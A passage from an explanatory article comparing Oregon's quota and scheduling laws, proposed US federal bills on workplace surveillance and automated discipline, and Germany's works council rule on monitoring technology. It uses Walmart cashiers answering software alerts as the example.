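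Oregon's warehouse quota law, in force since 2025, comes closest to the kind of rule a cashier might want. It bars covered employers from disciplining workers for missing a quota the employer never disclosed. If lawmakers extended the rule to shops and to response times, Walmart would have to tell cashiers about any target for answering alerts before disciplining them for missing it. Oregon has already been willing to regulate how large retailers manage their staff. Its scheduling law applies to retailers with at least 500 employees worldwide, including Walmart.

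### Federal bills on workplace software

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has backed two bills that members of Congress introduced in 2023. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would restrict workplace surveillance, including the monitoring of union organising. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying only on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and discipline. Neither has become law, and because bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, both would have needed reintroduction after 2024.

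Even if they had passed, they might not have helped the Oregon cashier much. An instruction to check an aisle probably doesn't count as an employment decision under the No Robot Bosses Act. The bill would matter more if software later recommended disciplining her for a slow response, because a person would have to review that recommendation, though only after the customer had left.

### Germany's stronger rule

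German workers can have a say before an employer switches on such a system. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

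A phone system that recorded how quickly each cashier answered alerts would very likely need this agreement. The works council could accept the alerts on condition that cashiers get a "busy" button and that managers see only team averages. The council would have less power if the system kept no records about individual workers. The rule has no effect in shops without a works council, and many German shops have none because employees have to organise an election first.

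Walmart has dealt with this law in Germany, where it ran stores until 2006. In 2005, German courts ruled that it could not introduce parts of its staff code of conduct, including a telephone hotline for reporting colleagues, without the works council's agreement.
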